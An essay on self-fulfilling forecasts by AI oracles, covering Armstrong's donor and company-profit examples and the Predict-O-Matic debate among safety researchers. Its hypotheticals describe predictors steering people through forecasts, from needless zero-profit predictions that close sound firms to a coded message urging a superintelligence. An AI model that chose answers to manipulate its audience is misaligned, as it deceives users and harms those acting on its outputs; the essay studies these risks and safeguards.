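A forecast that puts A comfortably ahead could also lower turnout among A's own supporters. Some people vote only when the race looks close, and they might decide they aren't needed.

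Rochberg, a graduate student working for the RAND Corporation, summarised a review of early research on how pre-election polls and broadcasts of early results affect elections. The review found no evidence of a large net effect on election results, but small effects were still possible, and there was some evidence of several. It also criticised the accuracy and relevance of the experiments on bandwagon effects.

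A small *net* effect could mean that few people react, or that bandwagon and underdog voters cancel each other out. Either way, the oracle's forecast has little effect on the result. But the balance might shift from one election to the next, and a forecaster who knew which kind of voter was more common would have more influence than one would expect from the average effect.

Forecasts probably matter most when voters have little else to go on. In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections*, Fleitas (1971) ran a voting experiment on elections in which people know little about the issues or parties and judge the candidates mainly as personalities. Local elections without party labels are the usual real example. An oracle could more easily decide one of these than a national election, in which most voters already favor a party.

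But party supporters respond to polls too. In a survey experiment with a national sample of American citizens, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was substantially behind. People who often discussed their vote with others were especially sensitive to the polls. This supports the bandwagon half of the story, but only for a candidate who would lose anyway. The oracle needs voters to desert a candidate who is a few points behind.

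British elections between 1885 and 1910 offer evidence from real votes, because voting took place over several days and an early leader could emerge before everyone had voted. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* notes that scholars still disagree about whether early leaders normally pull further ahead or the runners-up catch up. The answer may depend on the country and on whether people are reacting to opinion polls or actual results. Since even the direction of the effect is disputed, it is hard to defend the claim that the leader dependably gains 3 points.

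A smaller gain would be hard to detect. American pre-election polls in 2024 were off by about 2 percentage points, according to *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025). If a forecast had moved the vote by 1 point, polling error could easily have hidden it. In the original example, where A has 49%, a hidden effect slightly larger than 1 point would change the winner.

The 2024 forecasts also show a difficulty for the story, because they were often close to 50–50 and so gave people who want to back the winner nobody to follow. Forecasters who ignore their own influence will tend to publish figures like these in close races, where their influence could matter. The oracle in the story has to give a confident forecast that becomes justified only once people have read it.

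Stuart Armstrong, who has written several of the stories about self-fulfilling forecasts, concedes that real cases in politics tend to involve elections that could already have gone either way, where the forecast has only a small effect. He therefore thinks that in practice the result with a forecast is usually not far from the result without one.

A forecast that shifts few votes can still greatly change who is likely to govern. In the example, the forecast moves A's share of the vote by only 3 points in either direction, but A's chance of taking office goes from 31% to either 84% or 2%, depending on which true forecast the oracle publishes.

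## The donor who reacts to the forecast and the company told its profit

In the election example, a forecast moved the vote by only 3 points. Stuart Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors* describes a forecast that moves the outcome as far as the rules allow. A rich donor is willing to give a cause up to £2,000,000 and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks for a forecast of how much the cause will receive, then changes the amount on the cheque to £1 less than the forecast.

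The donor gives £1 less than the forecast, so a forecast of £1,000,000 brings the cause £999,999, and a forecast of £999,999 brings it £999,998. The only forecast that comes true is £0, because the donor can't give less than nothing. A more generous donor gives £1 more than the forecast, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, so the only forecast that comes true is £2,000,000. An oracle that makes only true forecasts therefore costs the cause a million pounds in the first case and earns it an extra million in the second, although the two donors' habits differ by only £2.

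One reader asked why the recipient wouldn't name the highest figure. Armstrong replied that this is the obvious choice for anyone who wants the money, but that his example is about a predictor rewarded for accuracy. A fundraiser dealing with the first donor would forecast £2,000,000, receive £1,999,999 and not mind the £1 error, while the predictor would give up the money to avoid it.

### Why a reaction of one pound is enough

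Whether the donor takes £100 or a single penny off the forecast, the only true forecast is £0. If *d* is the amount taken off, a forecast *P* comes true only if *P* = *P* − *d*, which is impossible unless *d* is zero. So no forecast above £0 can be right, and £0 is right only because the donor can't give less. If the donor were also a regulator who could fine the cause up to £5,000,000, the only true forecast would be a fine of £5,000,000.

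The size of the reaction does affect how quickly the forecasts reach £0. The cause might meet donors like this regularly and always forecast what the last one gave. Starting from £1,000,000, its forecasts would reach £0 after a million donors if each gave £1 less than forecast, and after 10,000 donors if each gave £100 less.

The true forecast would be the same whether the original cheque was for £50 or £1,900,000. Armstrong considers this the real problem, that as people refine their forecasts, the feedback between forecast and donor determines where the forecasts end up, regardless of the donor's original generosity.

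That result depends on the donor ignoring the cheque completely. The table shows what happens if the donor instead takes a weighted average of the original £1,000,000 and the forecast, and then subtracts a fixed sum.

| Weight on the forecast | True forecast if the donor takes off £1 | True forecast if the donor takes off £1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £999,998 | £998,000 |
| 0.9 | £999,990 | £990,000 |
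| 0.99 | £999,900 | £900,000 |
| 0.999 | £999,000 | £0 |
| 1 | £0 | £0 |

The gap between the cheque and the true forecast is the sum taken off, divided by the weight on the cheque. If a donor gives the cheque a tenth of the weight and takes off £1, the true forecast is £10 below the cheque. For the same £1 to bring the true forecast down to £0, the cheque could have no more than a millionth of the weight. So a tiny reaction can have an enormous effect, but only if almost nothing besides the forecast influences the outcome. Once the cheque has any weight, the size of the reaction matters again.

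### Looser accuracy, and donors who can't be forecast

One obvious remedy is to accept any forecast within £1 of the donation. Every forecast from £0 to £2,000,000 then passes. Their average is £1,000,000, which matches the original cheque, but Armstrong points out that this is a coincidence. If the cheque had been for £300,000, the same forecasts would have passed, with the same average. If the donor instead took £1 off forecasts up to £500,000 and £2 off anything higher, only forecasts up to £500,000 would pass, and their average would be £250,000.

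The looser standard also gives the oracle a choice. When it had to be exactly right, it could only say £0, but if it only has to be within £1, it can secure any donation up to £1,999,999 and still count as accurate.

Some donors make every forecast wrong. The generous donor would do this if anyone who forecast more than £1,999,999 got nothing. A forecast of £1,999,999 would bring in £2,000,000, and a forecast of £2,000,000 would bring in £0. Because of this sudden drop, the proof that a true forecast must exist doesn't apply.

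A commenter objected that some wrong forecasts are still much better than others. The oracle misses by £1 below the jump and by £2,000,000 at the top. But the same commenter also described a donor who adds £1 to any forecast below £1,000,000 and subtracts £1 from any forecast of £1,000,000 or more. Every forecast then misses by exactly £1, so none is better than another.

Philosophers have studied a starker version of the same problem. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes red when given the prediction that it will flash green, and vice versa. Such a box is easy to build, even in a world where the past completely fixes the future. More information, time or computing power would not help a predictor that has to reveal its answer to the box, because the box acts after receiving the answer. The prediction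 cannot be approximately right either, since there are only two possible outcomes.

The predictor could still be right in private if it announced green but wrote "red" on a piece of paper that the box never receives. One reader of the donor story similarly suggested that the recipient could tell the donor one amount while expecting another. That solves the problem for the recipient, but an oracle that does the same publishes a forecast it knows to be false.

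### The same effect between two ordinary players

Two ordinary people can together produce the same reaction as the donor. Armstrong compares the donor story with the game Almost Free Lunches, from his post *Nash equilibriums can be arbitrarily bad*. Two players each name an amount between £0 and £1,000,000, in pounds and pence. Both receive the lower of the two amounts, and whoever named the higher one pays the other 2p.

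If both players name £1,000,000, they both get it. But a player who names £999,999.99 instead gets £1,000,000.01, because the extra 2p more than makes up for the lost penny. The other player could then gain by going a penny lower. The only Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by choosing differently, is for both to name £0.

An oracle now announces that both players will name £600,000. If each believes this about the other and wants as much money as possible, both will name £599,999.99. Together they behave like a donor who gives a penny less than the forecast, and the only forecast that comes true is £0.

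Real players would probably not behave like this. Commenters recognised the game as a version of the "traveller's dilemma", and one said that experimental results are far from the equilibrium and quite close to the best joint outcome. Another said that almost nobody reaches the equilibrium in classroom tests of this kind of game, but admitted that the tests are not very complete. Armstrong would name £1,000,000 or £999,999.99, and he agreed that the game shows the limits of the Nash equilibrium as a model of how people decide.

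If most people name something close to £1,000,000 whatever the oracle announces, a forecast close to £1,000,000 will be nearly right. The slide to £0 happens only if players respond to every penny and expect each other to do the same.

### The company told its profit

Armstrong doesn't expect many perverse donors. He is more worried about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. In his main example, the owner of a company worth $1 million, with a yearly profit of $100,000, asks a smart AI to forecast next year's profit.

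If the AI forecasts zero profit, the owner assumes that the AI has foreseen a major problem, and gives up. The company closes and makes no profit, so the forecast is correct.

If the AI answers $10 million, the owner is baffled, because the whole company is worth only a tenth of that. The owner reviews the company's projects and finds that most are solid but one is a huge gamble that could pay off enormously. Only that project could explain the forecast, so the owner cancels the others and puts all the money into it. With the extra funding, the project succeeds.

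A forecast of $100,000 would presumably come true for the company, because the owner would carry on as before, whereas no forecast near £1,000,000 was exactly right for the donor. The AI can therefore give at least three accurate answers, and the owner's livelihood depends on which one it gives.

Armstrong counts a forecast as self-fulfilling if it equals the average of what would happen after publication. The $10 million forecast would therefore be correct if the gamble had a 10% chance of earning $100 million and otherwise earned nothing, even though nine out of ten owners who acted on the forecast would be ruined.

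A rule that penalises the square of the error would favour the most pessimistic forecast. Profits from the gamble have a standard deviation of $30 million. If the ordinary business's profits vary by about $20,000 a year, a forecast of $100,000 is typically off by about $20,000. A closed company earns exactly nothing every year, apart from the costs of closing, so an AI that maximised its score would forecast zero.

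An owner who gives up after hearing a forecast of zero profit has misread it. The forecast comes true because the owner closes the company, which may have no hidden problem. An owner who understood that the AI only selects forecasts that come true once published could ignore the zero and earn the usual $100,000. If the AI predicted that the owner would do this, zero would no longer be accurate and it would have to give a different forecast.

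The $10 million forecast is harder to dismiss. Even a well-informed owner learns something new about the business from it, namely that something they would do in response to the forecast earns $10 million on average. But the forecast doesn't show how risky the project is or whom it might harm.

### The forecast with a message in it

Armstrong's third forecast is a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. If you split the digits into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and match each number to a letter of the alphabet, they spell SUPERINT. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The superintelligence then produces exactly the profit needed to make the forecast come true on average. Armstrong adds that bad things might happen after that.

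The AI could have made this forecast without wanting any of this to happen. It could find the number by a simple search: for each possible forecast, work out what would happen after publication and measure the gap between the two, then publish the forecast with the smallest gap. No step evaluates whether one future would be better than another. If the AI's model of the world is good enough to show that this number would lead the owner to build the machine, and that the machine would deliver the profit, the number passes the test just as $100,000 does.

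The digits can be split into letters in 40 ways, and the message works only if the owner notices the one that begins a familiar word. Rounding the forecast to the nearest million, £192,117 million, would remove the message. But an owner told to expect £192 billion would still wonder what could earn that much, and rounding would leave the forecast of zero unchanged.

Armstrong calls this kind of forecast Quine-like, after programs that print their own source code. A forecast could be exactly right in almost any area if it led people to build an extremely powerful AI that then made it true. For a profit forecast, the AI could cancel out the chance events that would otherwise make the forecast wrong.

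### How accurate the strange forecasts would have to be

Armstrong argues that a purely predictive AI would steer people into such "exotic corners" only if forecasts of them were more reliably self-fulfilling than ordinary forecasts and the AI could find them.

He finds the first condition very hard to judge. The donor story makes him wary of relying on intuition, since a mismatch of £1 near the ordinary answer pushed the true forecast to the end of the range. But the coded forecast has a problem that the donor story lacks, because most owners told that their small company would make £192 billion would assume the software was broken and carry on as usual. The forecast would then be wrong by £192 billion.

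How much this risk matters depends on how people grade the AI. If an ordinary forecast typically misses by 20,000 and the penalty is the square of the error, the coded forecast scores better only if its chance of failing is below about 1 in 90 trillion, ignoring the exchange rate. Any plan that relies on a business owner spotting a code is far more likely to fail than that.

A rule that rewards only forecasts that are correct to the penny gives the opposite answer. Even a very good ordinary forecast would have about a 1 in 5 million chance of hitting the exact figure. The coded forecast would beat it if the plan had a better chance of working than that, which is still unlikely but no longer absurd. But a forecast of zero would beat them both if the owner were likely to close the company on hearing it.

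So a steep penalty for large errors discourages wild forecasts, at least until the AI is almost certain of its power over events, but not forecasts of zero, which incur only a small penalty when they fail and are perfectly accurate when they fulfill themselves.

### Learning to manipulate by degrees

Armstrong accepts that the second condition is a practical barrier for many designs. A simple sequence predictor, which continues a series of observations by following patterns in earlier ones, might never consider the strange forecasts. If it had only ever given standard stock market forecasts, it would be unlikely to suddenly produce a highly manipulative one.

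One commenter thought this settled the matter, because the past data contain no examples of forecasts that bring about strange new strategies. Armstrong answered that the AI might learn gradually. Even ordinary forecasts change people's behaviour a little, so it could learn which ones are most self-fulfilling and gain experience in managing its audience. The extreme cases would then extend what it was already doing. He expects the zero forecast that leads shareholders to close a company to become "quite standard".

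This might start with a struggling company. Suppose that if it stayed open, its profit would average $20,000 and typically land $20,000 above or below that. Forecasting zero would then give a smaller average squared error than forecasting $20,000 if more than half of the owners in this position closed after hearing the forecast. For the healthy company with a profit of $100,000, more than 96% of owners would have to close for zero to score better. An AI that learned from its results might therefore begin by forecasting zero only for weak companies. As those forecasts came true, owners would have more reason to believe the next one, and zero could become the best-scoring forecast for stronger companies too.

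This kind of learning depends on online training. The AI must also publish some forecasts that are gloomier than the facts justify, or it will never learn that they work.

Even with both in place, the path from closing weak companies to spelling out SUPERINT has a gap. A closed company is already perfectly predictable, so an AI graded on accuracy gains nothing by moving from zero to a stranger forecast. Armstrong's gradual route explains how a forecaster could come to give needlessly gloomy forecasts more convincingly than it explains how one could come to recommend a superintelligence. The AI would have a stronger incentive to go further if its audience couldn't shut down the subject of the forecast, such as a whole country's economy.

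### Ordinary donors and careful training

Armstrong himself gives the main reply to the donor story. He argues that a forecast would not change donations much, because they usually result from a longer process with several people and a definite purpose. Donors also can't give more than they have, and most have already decided roughly how much to give. He makes an exception for questions such as which share on an exchange is the most undervalued, because people can act on the answer directly by buying that share.

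This reply works less well for the company. Its owner is only trying to make sense of surprising news from a trusted source, and has no odd habit of adjusting figures. A donor who heard that the cause would receive nothing might also wonder what was wrong with it.

Others think the right training can remove the danger. In a later story, an oracle that completes texts writes a completion that makes itself true. The usual reply is that a model has no incentive to do this if training never rewards it for the effects of its published answers, a practice called careful credit assignment. Bengio and colleagues build their Scientist AI on the same principle, and also require that the results of using it not influence which predictors people select in future.

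That requirement is easy to break by accident. A firm could train a forecaster only on old records, then sell several versions and keep whichever had the best record with customers. If one version tended to forecast zero for weak companies, its record would look excellent. By keeping that version, the firm would reintroduce Armstrong's gradual learning, even though it never trained on a published forecast.

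Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Their proof covers harms that require many coordinated errors across different questions, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The proof applies poorly to the company stories, because a single number is enough to close the business.

Another safeguard in their design fits this case better. The system withholds an answer if it predicts that releasing it would carry too much more risk of harm than withholding it. A forecast of zero would fail this test if the designers counted the closure of a sound company as harm. But the same predictor estimates the risk, so the safeguard depends on how accurately it forecasts people's reactions.

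### What the owner wanted to know

A commenter on the donor story suggested that people usually want a different forecast, of what would happen if the AI gave no answer or some boring default. That forecast is £1,000,000 for the donor and $100,000 for the company.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, argues for forecasting what would have happened if nobody had seen the forecast. He proposes training an oracle to do this by sometimes erasing its answers before anyone reads them. The definition of such a forecast doesn't depend on the forecast's own effects. A self-fulfilling forecast could lie almost anywhere, and nobody can tell where without understanding the structure of the world very well. He also suggests comparing the forecast that assumes nobody sees it with one that doesn't, to estimate how manipulative the second might be. The two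 differ by £1,000,000 for the first donor, but by only £2 for a donor who gives the cheque half the weight and takes off £1.

Heitzig objects that anyone who has asked the question and read the answer is no longer in the world it describes. He is right, but how much this matters varies. A recipient who tells the first donor £1,000,000 gets £999,999, so the forecast misses by £1, although the only exactly true forecast is a million pounds away. In the toy economy, publishing the forecast of 6 raised the company's profit to 7.8, so the forecast was badly wrong. The size of the error depends on how people react to the silent forecast, and can't be reliably judged from how far that forecast is from a self-fulfilling one.

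The commenter who proposed the silent forecast also noted that it is useful only if people would behave normally without an answer. An owner who relied on the AI every year might panic if it suddenly said nothing, and the silent forecast would then describe a company run by a panicking owner.

Heitzig would have an oracle report a range. In the simplest version, one end is what would happen if the oracle stayed silent, and the other is the self-fulfilling forecast you reach by starting from that figure and repeatedly correcting it. This holds if the outcome never falls or jumps as the forecast rises, and if announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the figures in it would provoke on their own. For the first donor, the range is £0 to £1,000,000, which is very wide but has the original cheque as one of its ends.

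For the company, the same procedure starts at $100,000, the profit it would earn without a forecast. Publishing that figure doesn't change the profit, so the procedure stops there. It never tries zero or the coded number, so the owner is safe from both, but the owner also never hears about the $10 million project.

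## Predict-O-Matic and the dispute over whether a predictor looks for self-fulfilling answers

The AI that forecast a company's profit could find its strange answers by working out what would happen after each possible forecast and publishing one that would come true. Most forecasting systems don't do this. People on LessWrong have argued since at least 2012 about whether a system that doesn't would still favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", the best-known story on the subject, restarted the argument when it appeared in October 2019.

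### The 2012 argument about tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that studied the dangers of very capable AI. He thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, a tool that only reports its plans instead of carrying them out as an agent would. People could then check a proposed cure for cancer before anyone tried it.

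One commenter in the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* said that speaking to someone is a way of acting. The commenter imagined a patient asking a superintelligent tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool predicts a painful death. The horrified patient commits suicide and dies in pain, so the forecast is correct and the treatment costs nothing.

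Another commenter objected that the tool had failed by its own standard, because it counted the death as a cure after predicting no cure. The first commenter replied that the designers might have asked only for a cheap answer that was technically correct. That reply makes the example work by giving the tool a second aim, since the cost of treatment doesn't affect the score of a forecaster graded only on accuracy. A hopeful forecast would have been just as accurate if it had led the patient to seek proper care and recover.

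Someone else in the same discussion warned more generally that an oracle has an implicit drive to give the forecast most likely to be correct. A powerful oracle can also work out how each forecast would affect its readers, so it would publish strongly self-fulfilling forecasts without regard for human values.

The reply was that this takes a very specific design, in which the oracle considers how answering affects its own accuracy. A tool would look for the most accurate answer without considering that it was about to give one. On this view, programmers would have to build in the dangerous behaviour on purpose, and few would want to.

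The other side doubted that engineers would need to build in a predictor's ability to account for its own behaviour. A machine's behaviour is an ordinary fact about the world that follows from its design and installation, and the machine may have plenty of data about it. A general-purpose predictor could therefore take its own behaviour into account by default. The defender of tools answered that the predictor would first have to predict its own answer, which would be difficult, but then became less sure, because a predictor that detected its own past self-fulfilling forecasts might predict that it would make more of them, and so never stop.

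The defender also argued, while calling the point speculative, that a machine needs a powerful predictor inside it to estimate how accurate each possible forecast would be once published, and that an engineer who already had such a predictor could simply use it. But the inner predictor alone gives bad answers about roads and cafeterias, where people change their plans when they hear the forecast. Anyone running such a service would therefore have a good reason to add the step that accounts for publication.

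### The claim that strong predictors seek goals

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, had already made a stronger claim in March 2012. He argued in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* that many proposed oracles are either unsafe or as hard to build safely as a "Friendly AI", one that acts freely in the world and still serves human values. One type in his taxonomy, the Predictor, takes in data and gives probabilities for future data. The summary on LessWrong mentions the dangers that predictors might pursue goals different from people's and could influence people through their forecasts.

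The argument starts with a predictor that has a great deal of data about the real world. Its best model of the world will include the predictor itself being asked how likely some event is. In that model, the event depends partly on the answer people receive, so the probability the predictor gives depends on the effects of giving it. Muehlhauser concluded that the predictor in effect selects forecasts that make themselves accurate, and so has an implicit goal for the world to match its forecasts. He found this surprising because such a predictor only applies the rules of probability to data and never searches through its possible answers.

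One reader asked why the predictor would favor correct forecasts over incorrect ones, since the calculation seems to treat them alike. Another thought the argument showed only that the predictor's instructions were incomplete. They need a rule for cases where the right answer depends on which answer the predictor gives. That rule could be to choose the most accurate forecast, or to report that the question is circular.

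The second objection is more persuasive. A predictor with a perfect model of the startup founder, her investors and itself would have to give a forecast that comes true, but the argument doesn't show that it would prefer one such forecast to another. So the argument doesn't show that the predictor has a goal in any ordinary sense, though it could still ruin the founder's company by giving the lowest of those forecasts.

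### The story and its engineer

Demski's story is listed first among the posts in LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, with 364 points from readers' votes. This account is based on replies to the story and a review of it. They describe a prediction machine, the Predict-O-Matic, which learns by something like gradient descent. Gradient descent, the usual way of training AI systems, repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a model, each in the direction that reduces its error on the training examples.

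John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), published two days after the story, is the fullest of these replies. It quotes a passage in which an engineer considers the probability of an observation that depends on the machine's own prediction. The engineer reasons that the machine's answer isn't really separate from the observation it expects, so this is the probability of an event given that same event, "which just has to be one".

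If so, a machine that checked its forecasts this way would give every forecast a perfect score, and the check could not favour those that come true. But the success of the founder's company and the publication of a forecast about it are different events, and only some forecasts match the chance of success after they are published. The engineer's reasoning only works for a machine that doesn't represent its published answer separately from the event it predicts.

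A reviewer praised the story for showing in detail how complicated the idea of optimization is, but strongly disliked part 9, where the machine consciously influences people's personalities even though this makes its forecasts worse in the short term. The reviewer thought this contradicted the rest of the story, and would have minded it less if the machine had done it to maximize accuracy.

The objection matters because a predictor that accepts errors now for a later benefit is planning ahead. In a comment on Maxwell's post, Demski distinguishes this from several other possibilities. A predictor might choose self-fulfilling forecasts to reduce its error on each question separately. It might also tend towards such forecasts without any strategy. The dispute with Maxwell is mostly about these last two possibilities.

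### Maxwell's dualist predictor

In philosophy, dualism is the view that mind and body are separate kinds of thing. Maxwell borrows the word, with an apology in case he is misusing it, to describe how machine learning systems in 2019 searched data about themselves for patterns just as they searched any other data. He thought it a reasonable guess that more advanced systems would do the same.

A dualist Predict-O-Matic's model of the world may include a machine called Predict-O-Matic whose forecasts seem accurate, but the system treats that machine like any other object. Maxwell suspects that programmers would have to write special code to make the system identify the machine as itself and treat it differently.

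Maxwell's main argument is that the machine can't use its forecast as evidence while it is still working that forecast out. He says doing so would take time travel. Engineers could get around this by running the machine once, adding its answer to the data and running it again, but he advises against it. He also offers no guarantees if the machine receives data about its own reasoning while it is making the prediction.

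He contrasts this with a well-known stock analyst who thinks shares in Acme Corp are overpriced and will still be overpriced in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that investors will read the column and sell, so the shares may no longer be overpriced by then. The analyst therefore drops the column and looks for one that will still be true after people have read it.

A made-up example illustrates the extra work this takes. Suppose Acme's shares will be 20% too expensive next month if the analyst writes nothing. For every point of overpricing he forecasts, investors sell enough to remove 0.6 points. If he writes 20%, they remove 12 points, leaving 8%. His forecast comes true if he writes 12.5%, because investors then remove 7.5 points and leave 12.5%. To find this figure, he has to feed a draft of the column back into his picture of the market and revise it until it stops changing,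 because studying Acme more closely won't reveal it.

A dualist predictor that forecasts no reaction to its answer publishes 20% and is off by 12 points. Maxwell accepts this kind of mistake because the machine "doesn't care about looking bad". A consequence-blind oracle has the same drawback.

The two differ once the predictor's model of the world includes people listening to the Predict-O-Matic. To forecast Acme's price, the predictor may then need to forecast what the Predict-O-Matic will publish. Maxwell imagines a system that models most of the world roughly and whatever matters for the question in more detail. If it models the Predict-O-Matic in detail, it has to simulate a machine that is simulating a machine, and so on without end. A simple program would get stuck, making it useless but not necessarily dangerous.

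A better program might detect that it was wasting time and fall back on a rough summary, such as "this machine has a history of gloomy forecasts that come true". It could then forecast more gloom, but it would not have selected that forecast for being self-fulfilling. Maxwell offered $100 for a clear explanation of how a dualist predictor could still go wrong, and the winning answer described one that predicts its own behaviour without identifying it as its own.

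### Whether a simpler model would recognise itself

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied under Maxwell's post that training would tend to remove the dualism. He argued that machine learning favours simple models, so a model will usually take an obvious shortcut. If the training data contain so much about the predictor that it has to model itself, it holds the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its forecasts and once in its description of that machinery. A simpler model would use the same machinery for both.

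Maxwell answered that the data usually contain nothing about the model's inner workings. He thought a predictor would have to learn how it works, just as people have brains but still have to learn how brains work. He compared Hubinger's argument to expecting a file-compression program to compress its own source code unusually well because it "already knows about itself".

Hubinger replied that he meant the simplicity of the model, not how far the data could be compressed. In a system such as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, training produces all the information about how to make predictions, so a preference for simple models would shorten that information too. He also pointed out that people who know little about their brains still have good models of themselves.

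Maxwell and Hubinger agreed that a model's own predictions could be unusually easy for it to predict. But Maxwell denied that this would make the model aware of itself as an entity. Someone who sees a stapler in several rooms can assume that all staplers work alike without concluding that a single stapler is moving around the office. When Maxwell asked whether they now agreed, Hubinger said no, because he still expected the pressure towards simple models to prevent dualism.

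Hubinger's argument works better for storage than for calculation. Sharing the machinery means the model doesn't have to store a second copy, but to learn its own answer it still has to run that machinery inside itself, which leads back to the endless simulation. An approximation that takes little computation would avoid this. Hubinger's starting condition has also become easier to meet since 2019, because companies now train chatbots to identify themselves when asked, and the chatbots' training text includes a lot about earlier versions. That doesn't show that a model connects what it has learned about itself with the forecast it is about to give.

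### Training on the results of published forecasts

In his comments on Maxwell's post, Lukas Finnveden argued that gradient descent keeps whatever reduces error, whether or not the resulting model is dualist. If published forecasts affect the outcomes used in training, a dualist model will keep making mistakes like the one about Acme. A model that happened to account for its own influence would make fewer mistakes, so training would select for it.

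Maxwell was picturing offline training on a fixed record, where a model gains nothing by looking for self-fulfilling forecasts. Finnveden, who had been picturing online training, agreed that a model trained offline and then frozen would probably remain dualist.

To make his case, Finnveden described a very crude method that changes the model at random after every forecast, by an amount proportional to the error. In the Acme example, a forecast of 20% misses by 12 points, so the change is large. A forecast of 12% leads to a result of 12.8%, a miss of only 0.8 points, so the change is small. At 12.5% there is no error and the changes stop. If the questions vary, no single figure is correct for all of them, so the model stops changing only if it finds a self-fulfilling forecast for each question. Finnveden was fairly confident that this would happen given unlimited training time.

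Gradient descent is harder to analyse, as he admitted, because it calculates each change as if the forecast had no effect on the outcome. After a forecast of 20% and a result of 8%, it lowers the next forecast without allowing for the rise in the result that a lower forecast will cause. In the Acme example, the forecast still settles at 12.5% as long as the changes are small.

The training method can matter when more than one forecast would come true. Suppose forecasts of 10 and 50 would both be right on average, but results typically vary by 5 points around the first and by 1 point around the second. Gradient descent that starts near 10 may stay there, because it treats the variation as noise that the forecast doesn't affect. A system that tried both forecasts and learned from their scores would find an average squared error of 25 for the first and 1 for the second, and would move to 50.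 Online training can therefore lead to a self-fulfilling forecast without making the machine tend to seek out the most predictable future. That tendency requires a method that also gives the machine credit for changing the outcome.

Maxwell said that Finnveden's design sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. When Finnveden asked whether rewarding the Predict-O-Matic for correct forecasts in that way would lead it to make self-fulfilling ones, Maxwell answered, "Fair enough, I was thinking about supervised learning." Supervised learning is the standard method of fitting a model to examples with known answers. By the end, their disagreement was mostly about which machine the story described.

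But engineers may not notice which kind they are building. Finnveden suggested that people who forget that forecasts affect events might grade the machine's predictions against what later happens and think of this as ordinary training on data. They would expect one correct answer when there could be any number. He thought people were unlikely to overlook this for long in the real world. Maxwell granted that a machine with a record of its own past forecasts and their outcomes might learn to make its forecasts more self-fulfilling.

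### Reaching the same answers without a search

Demski agreed with most of what Maxwell had said about timing, but he thought a predictor could estimate its next answer fairly well without time travel if its past answers followed a pattern. The estimate becomes less reliable if the answers start to change quickly, perhaps because the predictor is reacting to its own estimates.

He considered it critical whether the system explicitly looks for forecasts that come true once published. If it does, it has to choose among them, even if only at random, and that choice steers the world. If it doesn't, it still has to give some answer when its forecasts affect events. Demski warned against assuming that such a system never makes self-fulfilling forecasts. It may settle on them anyway, or it may go on contradicting itself forever.

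The Acme figures can produce either result. Suppose the same situation recurs every month and a dualist predictor, which does not account for its own influence, always forecasts whatever happened the month before. The left half of the table uses the original reaction, in which investors remove 0.6 points of overpricing for each point forecast. In the right half, they remove a full point.

| Month | Forecast, weaker reaction | Result | Forecast, stronger reaction | Result |
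|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 8% | 15.2% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 10.9% | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.5% | 0% | 20% |

With the weaker reaction, the forecasts converge on 12.5%, the figure the analyst had to search for. With the stronger reaction, they alternate between 20% and 0% forever, although a forecast of 10% would come true. The predictor uses the same simple method in both cases, and only the readers' behaviour differs.

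Demski's example is a person who often asks the machine what they are going to do, and then often does it. The first forecasts describe the person's ordinary habits. Following them makes the person's behavior more regular, the machine learns the more regular pattern, and the behavior becomes more regular still. In Demski's view, the machine and the person together search for self-fulfilling forecasts, even though nobody told the machine to look for them.

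Suppose someone has soup for lunch on 40% of days, salad on 30% and a sandwich on 30%. Each morning a machine names the likeliest lunch. The person eats what it names half the time and otherwise chooses as usual. If the machine names soup, the person has soup on 70% of days. But if an odd week in the records had led the machine to name salad, the person would have salad on 65% of days, and the new records would confirm the forecast. Either habit can last, and which one forms depends on the data the machine started with.

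Demski adds that the machine will settle especially on forecasts that work well as suggestions. It can find these only if its forecasts vary. If it predicted soup every morning, it would get no evidence that this person would have followed a suggestion of salad more readily.

He also thinks a good predictor might foresee the whole process and "jump ahead", starting with the forecast that months of use would have led to. More of the search for a self-fulfilling forecast would then happen inside the machine, though with much weaker guarantees of success than in a program written to find such forecasts.

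Maxwell took up this point in his follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*. He imagines operators who repeatedly ask the machine the same question, adding its latest forecast to the data each time. They get a different answer every time and try to work out what is wrong, until the machine begins to repeat a self-fulfilling answer. He accepts that the machine might predict all this and give the final answer at once. But he notes that a detailed enough forecast would show the operators the whole sequence, which might give them a chance to avoid an outcome they didn't want.

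## Predictors that do not know they are predicting themselves

In July 2019, Steven Byrnes proposed deliberately building an oracle with no self-model, meaning that it doesn't represent itself as the source of its answers. He argued that such an oracle wouldn't try to steer anyone because it wouldn't know that it could affect anything. Three months later, Maxwell described his similar dualist predictor, which treats itself like any other object.

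### An oracle with no idea of itself

The oracle in Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) learns by filling in hidden parts of its data, which might include everything on the internet. If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from news stories that an AI project is using a supercomputer there, but it will never conclude that the project is about itself.

Such an oracle doesn't know it has an audience, so nobody can ask it for advice. Engineers would write a program to search its picture of the world. To find a cure for cancer, the program would look for the most likely scenario in which somebody finds one within ten years. In that scenario, a university scientist might combine an immune therapy with a blood therapy, and people would then try the combination in real life.

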